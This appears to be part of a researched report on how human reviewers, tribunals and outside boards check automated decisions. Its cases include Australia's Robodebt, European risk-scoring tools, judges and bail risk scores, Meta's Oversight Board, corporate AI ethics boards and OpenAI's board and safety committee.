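Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had staff who were meant to check its debt notices, and an independent tribunal could cancel any debt that came before it. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled that the software's method did not prove that anyone owed money. The government accepted the rulings in those cases but kept using the method on everyone else, so the tribunal had almost no effect on the scheme as a whole.

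### How averaging produced false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt's software took the pay employers had reported to the tax office for a longer period, often a year, and averaged it across the fortnights. If this average was higher than the income a person had reported at the time, the welfare department asked for an explanation. If the person did not reply, or the department found the explanation unsatisfactory, it claimed the difference as a debt and added a 10 per cent "recovery fee" (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*).

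Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then stops work to study, and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the second half. Suppose also that a claimant can earn $200 a fortnight before losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. (These rates are invented, and simpler than the real ones.)

| | Her actual income | Her averaged income |
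|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $100 |
| "Overpayment" over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

With the fee, the department would demand $5,720 from someone who owed nothing. Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full time for six months before becoming a student. She later brought the test case that made the government admit the debts were unlawful.

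Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes, but few welfare recipients have such steady pay. Peter Whiteford analysed the issue for the royal commission that investigated the scheme. According to a summary published by Austaxpolicy, fewer than 3 per cent of youth payment recipients with any income had stable earnings over a tax year. Even among parenting payment recipients with any income, the figure was only 5 to 10 per cent.

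Before Robodebt, officials investigated the most suspicious mismatches by hand and often asked the employer for details. The new scheme left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. According to Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, the government went from raising 20,000 debts a year to 20,000 a week at the peak.

### What the tribunal ruled

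People who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first tier heard their cases in private, without the department present, and could replace the department's decision with its own.

Terry Carney, the law professor whose lecture supplies the figures above, was a part-time member of the tribunal. In March 2017 he ordered the department to answer several legal questions about a debt and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt. This was the first of his five such rulings, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

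Murphy (2021) noted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, when he approved a settlement for the scheme's victims, that the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017. Kyrou counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the method, and about 114 that accepted it. Tribunal members therefore sided against the software in roughly 79 per cent of these decisions.

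However, Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts by Carney's count. Even if each of the 431 decisions cancelled one of them, the tribunal corrected only about one debt in 1,800. Almost everyone else either paid or waited. Murphy put the unlawful claims at no less than $1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people, and found that the government had collected about $751 million of it. (Carney's figure of 526,000 people is higher.)

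### Why the rulings changed so little

A tribunal member decides afresh what an official should have decided about one person's debt. The ruling replaces the official's decision but doesn't bind officials in later cases, because it isn't a precedent in the way a court's judgment is. The law required the head of the department to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but the royal commission found that nobody had told the head about the rulings against averaging.

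The official who managed the appeals branch had not read the key ruling either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports her evidence that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, which works out to about 33 per person.

Claimants were in a worse position because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. Someone who received a debt notice in 2018 had no way of knowing that members had been cancelling debts like hers for two years. The department knew, but it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's decision in later cases, although in Kyrou's view its duty to litigate fairly required it to.

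An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would usually have led to a published decision, but a claimant who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) pointed out that the department had an absolute right to appeal if it thought the first tier was wrong. Austaxpolicy mentions only one second-tier case up to then, brought by a claimant who had won at the first tier but thought the recalculated debt was still too high.

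The department's lawyers had found no legal error in the adverse rulings that it could appeal. One recommendation against appealing, in May 2018, also included a warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department still did not stop averaging. Because some tribunal members accepted the method, it "felt free to reject the reasoning" of those who did not, in the royal commission's words, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

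Robodebt ended in court. In November 2019 the government agreed to a declaration that Amato's debt was invalid, and it later promised to refund what it had collected. Murphy wrote that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing. In 2021 he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, but the royal commission later released thousands of documents that his court had not seen. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, on top of the first of $112 million. By then the victims were also alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent.

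The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal publish important first-tier social security decisions, and that the department bring them to its senior officials' attention. A new tribunal took over in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president can refer a case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must consider when similar issues arise. Kyrou, a judge who was the old tribunal's last president, believes these powers would have led the tribunal to act against Robodebt by March 2017. He admits that an agency could still avoid a senior panel ruling by offering to settle.

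Carney is less optimistic, because a tribunal can notice a pattern only if enough people appeal, and he calculates that only about one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The royal commission also wanted the government to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. When Carney published his lecture in 2026, the government had proposed no such law, and its consultation paper had left out the audit body.

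### Reviewers who see every case and rarely disagree

The tribunal that reviewed Robodebt decisions heard very few cases and ruled against the software's decision in most of them. Officials in Poland and Spain saw the software's output in every case but seldom changed it.

The Polish system scored unemployed people's answers to 24 questions and used the scores to sort the people into the three groups described in the previous section. In 2019, Jędrzej Niklas reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch that job-centre staff had changed the group assigned by the software in fewer than one case in 100 (the official figure was 0.58 per cent).

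Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software suggests a risk level, which helps determine how much protection the woman receives. The officer can raise the level but not lower it. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the suggested level in 95 per cent of cases.

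Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, whether a prisoner will reoffend. The estimate informs decisions about leave and parole. AlgorithmWatch's Naiara Bellio reported in 2021 that staff had disagreed with the tool in 3.2 per cent of cases.

| System | Who can change the result | Share changed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | The adviser | 0.58% | Poland's constitutional court ruled against it in 2018, and the government scrapped it in 2019 |
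| VioGén | The police officer, upwards only | About 5% | The interior ministry launched a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025 |
| RisCanvi | Prison staff | 3.2% | Catalonia was still using it when Eticas published an audit in 2024 |

The Polish court held that the government needed an act of parliament, not just a ministerial regulation, to decide which personal data the system could use. It did not object to the low override rate. In Spain, VioGén 2 dropped the lowest of the old risk levels, "not appreciated".

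These percentages are not directly comparable. VioGén's figure leaves out every case in which an officer thought the risk was lower than the software's rating, because the system did not let officers lower it. All three figures may also miss some human influence, because staff help produce the data. For example, a Polish adviser who wanted to put someone in a different group could in principle record a borderline answer differently, and this would not count as an override.

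Low override rates matter most if the software is often wrong, and it is hard to establish how often VioGén is wrong. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, in a review of 98 killings of women VioGén had assessed, the system had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. A useful system could produce a similar pattern. Suppose it rates 90,000 women as low-risk, of whom one in 10,000 is killed, and 10,000 women as high-risk, of whom five in 10,000 are killed. Nine women in the low-risk group and five in the high-risk group would be killed, even though women in the high-risk group face five times the danger. To judge the officers, we would need to know how many of the 55 files contained warnings that a careful reader would have acted on.

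### Judges who override often

American judges have been much more willing to reject an algorithm's advice. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Release without paying money became the default for defendants the tool rated as low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied the effects using records from more than a million criminal cases. If judges had followed the recommendations, 90 per cent of defendants would have been released this way immediately. Only 29 per cent were, so judges rejected at least two-thirds of the recommendations for release.

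The law initially changed how judges set bail, but they drifted back to their old habits. The number of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new crimes rose too. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends. However, Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

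It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to override an algorithm's recommendation, because we can see whether a defendant commits a crime after she releases him, but not what he would have done if she detains him. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, addresses this problem by using the near-random assignment of bail cases to judges in a large American city. Because of this assignment, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average. The lenient judges release some defendants whom the strict judges would have detained, and the behaviour of those defendants shows roughly what the detained ones would have done.

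When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. There was suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to highly salient events.

An override that makes predictions worse can still be defensible. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges also received risk scores, and found that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people are less culpable. As Green notes, officials are expected to apply rules consistently and to respond to individual circumstances. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter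 sentence may understand the risk score but think that something else matters more.

### A randomised trial with one judge

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly determined whether a judge would see a defendant's risk score before deciding on bail. Their 2023 analysis of 1,891 cases found that seeing the score had little effect on average on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They found weak evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women and harsher towards men with high scores.

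A second analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues including Imai, examined how accurately the judge imposed cash bail. The score did not make the judge more accurate, but replacing the judge with either the score or a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would have made the decisions worse.

This result can be reconciled with the study by Angelova and colleagues, which found that one judge in ten beat the algorithm in the city they studied. The Wisconsin trial tested a different tool and involved a single judge, who may have been one of the few who do better than an algorithm. We can't conclude much about judges in general from the trial, but it shows that a court can use a local trial to find out whether its judges improve on its tool.

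### What reviewers do with a wrong answer

A study of child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had an unusually encouraging result. The staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate, using a risk score shown with each report. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they could compare the score with what the caller said and the county's records.

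In experiments, researchers can plant the errors themselves. In an early example, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid.

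Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc later ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. People may defer to an algorithm for the same reasons they defer to a colleague, in which case a second human opinion wouldn't necessarily prevent undue deference.

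More recent experiments imitate current uses of AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. With no recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

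Knowing about AI does not seem to be enough to protect people from its errors. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues described a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, and the others scored 85 per cent. The trial was small, and real consultations offer more chances to notice a mistake.

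The effort an override takes also affects how often reviewers make one. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues tested 2,784 people on an annotation task and required some of them to correct any AI suggestion they rejected. Those people accepted more of the wrong suggestions than the others did. An agency that requires a form or written explanation for each override, but nothing when the reviewer agrees, may therefore discourage reviewers from correcting errors.

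### Telling justified agreement from rubber-stamping

For Robodebt, the evidence on file largely shows whether a tribunal member had good reason to agree with the software. The court's 2021 declaration covered debts for which the department had relied only on tax data and had no evidence that the person earned a steady income. A member therefore had good reason to accept averaging if payslips showed the same amount every fortnight, but not if the tax record was the only evidence. An auditor could sort the 114 decisions that accepted averaging by whether they had such evidence.

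In the Polish job centres, a second adviser could have interviewed a random sample of people without seeing their assigned group. If the second adviser chose the same group nearly every time, the 0.58 per cent would look reasonable. If she chose a different group in a fifth of the cases, her colleagues had probably been leaving mistakes uncorrected, although some of the difference could be ordinary disagreement between advisers.

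VioGén needs a different check, because the reviewer's decision affects the outcome. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and the police then protect her, the absence of an attack does not show that the officer was wrong. A better check would have officers record their own estimate before they see the software's, and have specialists examine a sample of cases where the two agreed. The same check would work for RisCanvi, where someone kept in prison has no chance to show that he would have behaved well on parole.

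A court can copy the Wisconsin trial for bail decisions by withholding the score in randomly chosen cases. If a judge's decisions match the tool's recommendations just as often when she hasn't seen them, she is probably reaching the same conclusions by herself. If they match far more often when she has seen them, seeing the score is changing her decisions, and the court then has to find out whether it improves them.

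## What have outside oversight and ethics boards changed?

The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals got its powers from an act of parliament. Some companies and police forces have set up outside boards that no law requires, and decided how much power to give them. The most powerful is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. The Board can give Meta binding orders about individual posts, but only advice about the rules that apply to everyone. The ethics boards of Axon, Google and West Midlands Police could only advise.

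### How the Oversight Board decides a case

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted a kind of supreme court for Facebook. According to Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019), the company hoped its content oversight board would make decisions about what people may say on the platform more consistent. The board chose its first cases in October 2020.

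A user who disputes Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up must first exhaust the company's own appeals, and then has 15 days to appeal to the Oversight Board. Meta can also refer cases. Under the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), staff sort the submissions and a committee of at least three Board members chooses cases by majority vote, normally within 90 days. A majority of the full Board can overrule the committee. Under the charter (Oversight Board, 2023), members should look for cases that could guide later decisions, so a user with a strong complaint about an ordinary post will probably not get a hearing.

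Staff assign each standard case to a panel of five members, chosen at random as far as availability allows. At least one must come from the region that the post mainly affects. Meta supplies the post, its history and the company's reasons for its decision. The panel can ask for more information, but Meta may refuse if it thinks the information is unnecessary or sees a legal, privacy or technical obstacle.

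The five panel members deliberate in private, and none may abstain. They aim for consensus, but three votes are enough. Their draft then goes to the whole Board, which can have 11 to 40 members. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review* (2024) calls this step approval by the full Board. The other members can comment, and a majority of them can send the case to a new panel, but they cannot rewrite the ruling. In urgent cases the panel decides alone within 30 days.

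Meta must carry out a ruling within seven days unless doing so would break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and apply the ruling to them if it judges that it has the technical capacity.

Policy recommendations do not bind Meta, nor do the longer policy opinions it can request. Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days. This resembles the duty to give reasons in *Bradley*, except that no court examines whether Meta's reasons are good enough.

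In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended that Meta suspend his accounts for six months. Meta had to follow the order but not the recommendation. It removed the video and declined to suspend the accounts.

### A binding ruling on one video

According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a Facebook user posted a realistic fake video of a Labour councillor in Scotland in November 2025. In the video, she seemed to welcome refugees even if they raped women. The councillor and another user reported it, and both appealed when Meta left it up. No human at Meta had reviewed it when the other user appealed to the Board. After the Board raised the case, Meta reviewed the video, decided that it broke no rules, and left it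 up without labelling it as AI-generated.

Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) gives some of Meta's reasons. None of Meta's "trusted partners", outside organisations that alert it to harmful posts, had flagged the video, and Meta did not think it directly interfered with an election. The video had no AI label because its uploader had not disclosed how it was made.

On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech. Meta had argued that the video referred only to some refugees, but the majority thought it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. A minority thought the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed opinions and that political speech deserved more protection. Meta said it would take the video down.

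Meta had considered the same video and reached the opposite conclusion, so the Board clearly changed the outcome. But its order came ten months after the video appeared. Research on the social network X, cited in Jahangir (2026), *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, suggests that a post typically reaches 80 per cent of its audience within about 15 hours. If Facebook is at all similar, most of the people who would ever see the video had already seen it.

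Sometimes Meta reverses a decision once the Board selects the case. Meta had removed two videos that users posted to draw attention to sexual harassment on buses in India and Brazil. NDTV Profit reports that Meta restored both, with age limits and warning screens, after the Board intervened. When Meta admits such a mistake, the Board can publish a short "summary decision" about the original error. Similarly, judges on the surveillance court changed many applications before the government formally submitted them. A count of formal orders would miss both kinds of influence.

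### A recommendation about one word

Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous people. The company presumed that the word was always praise, though people also use it for victims of violence and in news reports. Meta removed more posts over "shaheed" than over any other single word.

Meta had begun reviewing the rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a change, and it then asked the Board for a policy opinion. In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to stop removing posts for the word alone, and to act only when a post also showed signs of violence or otherwise praised the person or group. Meta accepted most of this advice and changed the rule later that year.

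The Board's staff then tried to measure the effect by comparing March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025. Among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word was 19.5 per cent higher in the second period. This does not prove that the new rule caused the increase, because the study had no comparison group and the second period began days after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, which may have led more people to write about martyrs.

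Still, Meta changed the rule within months of the Board's advice, after failing to do so for years. The Board probably had real influence here, partly because Meta was internally divided over the rule.

### Who counts the recommendations?

People submitted 558,235 cases to the Oversight Board in 2024, a third more than the year before, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The Board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 submissions: 32 standard, 31 summary and two urgent. Meta counts only 19 summary decisions in its *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*. With so few rulings, the Board can directly correct very few of Meta's mistakes, so most of its effect on users has to come through its recommendations.

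The Oversight Board had made 317 recommendations by the time of its annual report, which says that Meta has carried out, is working on or already does 74 per cent of them. The Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says that Meta "has implemented 75%", but the breakdown in the annual report shows a lower share implemented.

| Status in August 2025, as judged by the Board | Number | Share |
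|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying whether it was feasible | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

Published information confirms that Meta has fully implemented about a fifth of the recommendations, and fully or partly implemented a third. The rest of the 75 per cent are recommendations that Meta says it has implemented, without published confirmation, or has not finished implementing.

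Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Jahangir reports that Meta had committed to 80 per cent of them or was exploring whether they were feasible. That figure therefore includes recommendations that Meta had not agreed to carry out and may later reject.

Meta and the Oversight Board can disagree about whether Meta has carried out a recommendation. When Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track how posts spread, the Board asked Meta to give the tool's former users access to a replacement within three weeks of applying. As proof, the Board requested a list of those users and how long each had waited. In its status report for late 2025, Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, and marked the recommendation "complete". Meta had improved the application process,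 which may have helped researchers, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the former users got access within three weeks.

A second recommendation about the same tool asked for a survey in which at least 75 per cent of researchers said the replacement let them continue their work. Meta also marked this recommendation complete. It mentioned its contacts with users and improvements to the tool, but did not mention a survey.

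### The change on which nobody asked the Board

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, in which independent organisations rated posts. Its replacement, Community Notes, lets users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigration and gender, and stopped using automated systems to look for less serious violations.

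This was probably the largest change to Meta's speech policy since the Board began its work. Meta could have requested a policy opinion first, as it had on "shaheed", but did not. The Board could respond only through its existing cases. In April 2025 it published a group of decisions in which it criticised the change as hasty and said Meta had not shown whether it had assessed the human rights risks beforehand.

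In one of those decisions, about posts that supported anti-immigrant riots in Britain, the Board recommended that Meta keep comparing Community Notes with fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume, and publish the results. At the end of 2025 Meta was still "assessing feasibility". It said users were reaching agreement on notes faster than before, but gave no comparison with fact-checkers.

The change also affected the Board's binding power. The Board judges Meta's decisions against the company's own policies and values, with attention to human rights. If Meta rewrites a rule to allow a post, the Board has less basis for ordering the post's removal. Meta can therefore reduce the effect of future rulings while still complying with them.

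### Advice on taking Community Notes worldwide

In November 2025 the Board accepted a request from Meta for advice on extending Community Notes beyond the United States. Meta asked which factors should lead it to exclude a country and how to weigh them, but not whether the programme was a good substitute for fact-checking.

The Board answered in March 2026, advising Meta to leave out or treat with great caution countries with repressive governments, armed conflicts, approaching elections or a history of coordinated disinformation. It also went beyond the question and doubted whether notes could serve as Meta's main defence against misinformation. Notes appear late, few are published, and a published note doesn't affect how widely a post spreads.

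Meta published only 900 notes in the first six months of the American programme, according to Jahangir, while over a similar period it put fact-checking labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. These figures exaggerate the difference, because Meta can apply one fact-check to many copies of the same claim. But even at 1,000 labels per fact-check, 35 million labels would have required about 35,000 fact-checks.

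Meta told the Board that it had "limited data" from the American programme, although the Board had asked a year earlier for the kind of evaluation that would have supplied the data. The Board therefore had to advise on a worldwide expansion without knowing how well the first stage had worked.

The opinion obliges Meta only to reply, and Meta had not responded publicly when the opinion was published. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which represents fact-checkers, immediately cited it in arguing that notes alone would not meet Meta's duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that law, independent auditors have had to check each year since July 2025 whether companies keep their commitments on disinformation.

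### Deepfakes, and a label that was missing

The Board's September 2026 rulings began with appeals from users. Besides the councillor's case, the Board decided one about a Muslim activist who had talked about menstrual health on television. Someone had altered the interview to ridicule her. Infostart reports that Meta's systems automatically closed both the complaint about the video and the later appeal.

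The Board called Meta's rules on AI fakes consistently and fundamentally inadequate. It recommended that Meta use signs of AI manipulation to prioritise complaints, put "high risk" labels on more fakes, and penalise accounts that keep sharing deceptive ones. Meta agreed to remove the councillor's video but has until mid-November 2026 to answer the recommendations.

Meta introduced its AI labels on the Board's advice. After a case about a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, the Board recommended that Meta label manipulated content rather than remove it, and Meta began to do so in May 2024. In 29 days that October, Facebook users saw more than 360 million labelled items, and Instagram users saw 330 million. This is one of the Board's clearest successes. But the councillor's video, a case in which users most needed a label, had none because its uploader had not admitted to using AI,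 and people who want to deceive others seldom admit it.

In October 2026 the Board publicly criticised Meta without a case before it. Meta's automated systems had disabled the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before planned demonstrations. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that the Board thought the account should have been in a Meta programme that gives prominent accounts extra checks. Meta apologised for the error.

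Meta had also restricted advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his re-election campaign. The Board complained that Meta still had no public measure of how well it protects elections, according to Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026). The Board had asked for one after Brazil's 2022 presidential election.

Brazil's electoral court had more power. According to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026), it gave Meta 24 hours to show that it was treating the two candidates equally and doubled a daily fine for failing to comply with an order.

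### Axon: advice followed, then ignored

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. A year later the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and the company agreed.

In 2022 Axon asked the board about a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. After long discussion, the members voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected, and members had pleaded with the company not to announce it.

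Within days, Smith said Axon was pausing the project, and nine board members, a majority, resigned. The board's contribution to the pause is hard to judge because many other people had also condemned the plan. But the members could tell the public that they had studied a smaller version and voted against it, which made it harder for Axon to present the drones as a carefully considered idea.

However, a board can resign only once, and when Axon replaced its board with a new advisory council, the members who had objected most strongly were no longer there to examine the next proposal. Axon had followed the old board's advice on face recognition for about six years when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its cameras with the technology in December 2025. Barry Friedman, the old board's chair, told the Associated Press that he was concerned about the lack of public debate and expert scrutiny.

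### Google: a council that never met

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. It was to have eight members, meet four times that year and consider subjects such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

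Google's outside council gave no advice, so its case can't tell us whether Google would have listened. The case does show that a company cannot count on an outside board to improve its reputation. Google's employees had no formal say over the council, but they had enough practical authority to end it because Google needed their cooperation.

### West Midlands Police: advice in public

West Midlands Police, one of Britain's largest forces, and the region's elected police commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019. Its members, mostly from outside the police, examine algorithms that the force's analysts propose. They can advise the force to go ahead with a project, change it or drop it, but the chief constable decides. The committee publishes its minutes and many of the papers it receives.

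In 2020 the committee considered a system meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had found a coding error. *Wired* reported that the system's claimed accuracy, which had been as high as 75 per cent, fell below 20 per cent for the West Midlands once they corrected it. The committee unanimously advised against continuing, and the police did not put the system into use.

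A force might well have abandoned such an inaccurate system without any advice, so its abandonment is weak evidence of the committee's control. But because the committee had published the documents, *Wired* could report that the government had funded a violence predictor that did not work. The public might never have learned this otherwise.

Marion Oswald, who chaired the committee, later studied its work with colleagues. They valued its independent questioning but found problems with resources and with following up its advice. Her role makes her well informed about the committee but not independent of it. Follow-up matters because the committee mostly sees projects before officers use them, so it may persuade analysts to add a safeguard and never learn whether officers follow it.

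### Cheap legitimacy or a useful record?

A sceptic could say that these boards let organisations look accountable at little cost. Meta contributed $30 million to the Oversight Board in 2024, less than two hours of its revenue that year. In return, Meta can say, as Turner does, that it takes part in an "industry-leading model of independent oversight".

Meta has even used one request for advice as part of its answer to another. In 2023 the Board asked Meta to publish research on whether its penalties deter accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. Meta marked the request complete without citing any such research. One reason it gave was that the Board was now reviewing Community Notes.

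The sceptical reading fits the large decisions best. Meta did not consult its Oversight Board before it ended American fact-checking, and Axon announced its drones after its ethics board had rejected a more modest trial. But Meta has accepted many recommendations about user notices, labels and exceptions to its rules. These can matter a great deal to the people affected, though most do not threaten the company's strategy.

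The sceptic has more trouble explaining cases where a board made the company do something it did not want to do. Meta removed the councillor's video although its staff had decided to keep it. The Board also says Meta has kept its promise to honour every ruling on individual posts. A company that wanted only good publicity could have set up a board with no binding powers, as most have.

The other reading is that a board creates a public record that makes some choices harder. Meta can decline a recommendation, but it has to do so openly. The Board can return to advice that Meta has not fully carried out, as it did in 2026 over the missing public measure of how well Meta protects elections. Outsiders can use these records too. A journalist used the West Midlands committee's papers, and European fact-checkers used the Oversight Board's opinion on Community Notes.

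The consequences for Meta of going against the Oversight Board's published warnings depend on who reads them and what those readers can do. If Meta drops fact-checking in Europe, auditors can compare its decision with the warnings, and regulators can act on the auditors' findings. In the United States, where Meta has already dropped fact-checking, no auditor is responsible for making that comparison.

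## Can a board committee stop the release of an AI model?

The boards at Meta, Axon and Google had only the powers that the companies chose to give them. A company's own directors have more formal power, because they can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors did so in November 2023 but had to take him back. A committee of OpenAI's board now has the narrower power to hold back individual models, and its chair says the company has complied whenever the committee used it. The public record does not show what would happen if the committee blocked a model that management was determined to release.

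### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole enterprise, including the subsidiary that sold ChatGPT. Investors had no vote on the board's members. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as board chair and resigned.

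The directors had the right to remove Altman. A law firm that later investigated for a new board concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

But the directors could not make employees stay. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too. Many staff were loyal to Altman, and the directors had told them very little about why he had to go. Employees also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and nobody would pay that if the company was falling apart.

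Microsoft made OpenAI employees' threat to leave believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and the company offered jobs to OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, but it had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did.

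The directors now had to choose between taking Altman back and controlling an organisation with hardly any employees. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission to benefit humanity. That is a defensible reading of the board's duty, but if the directors had held out, Altman and most of the staff would probably have gone on building the same kind of AI at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say.

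Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The old directors won some concessions: D'Angelo stayed on, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and the new board commissioned the investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

A smaller decision might have stood, because engineers who would resign over the loss of their chief executive are unlikely to resign over a three-week delay to a model. A panel that rules only on individual releases therefore needs much less cooperation from staff and investors, at least until it blocks a release that the company's finances depend on.

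### The power to halt a release

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee has four members.

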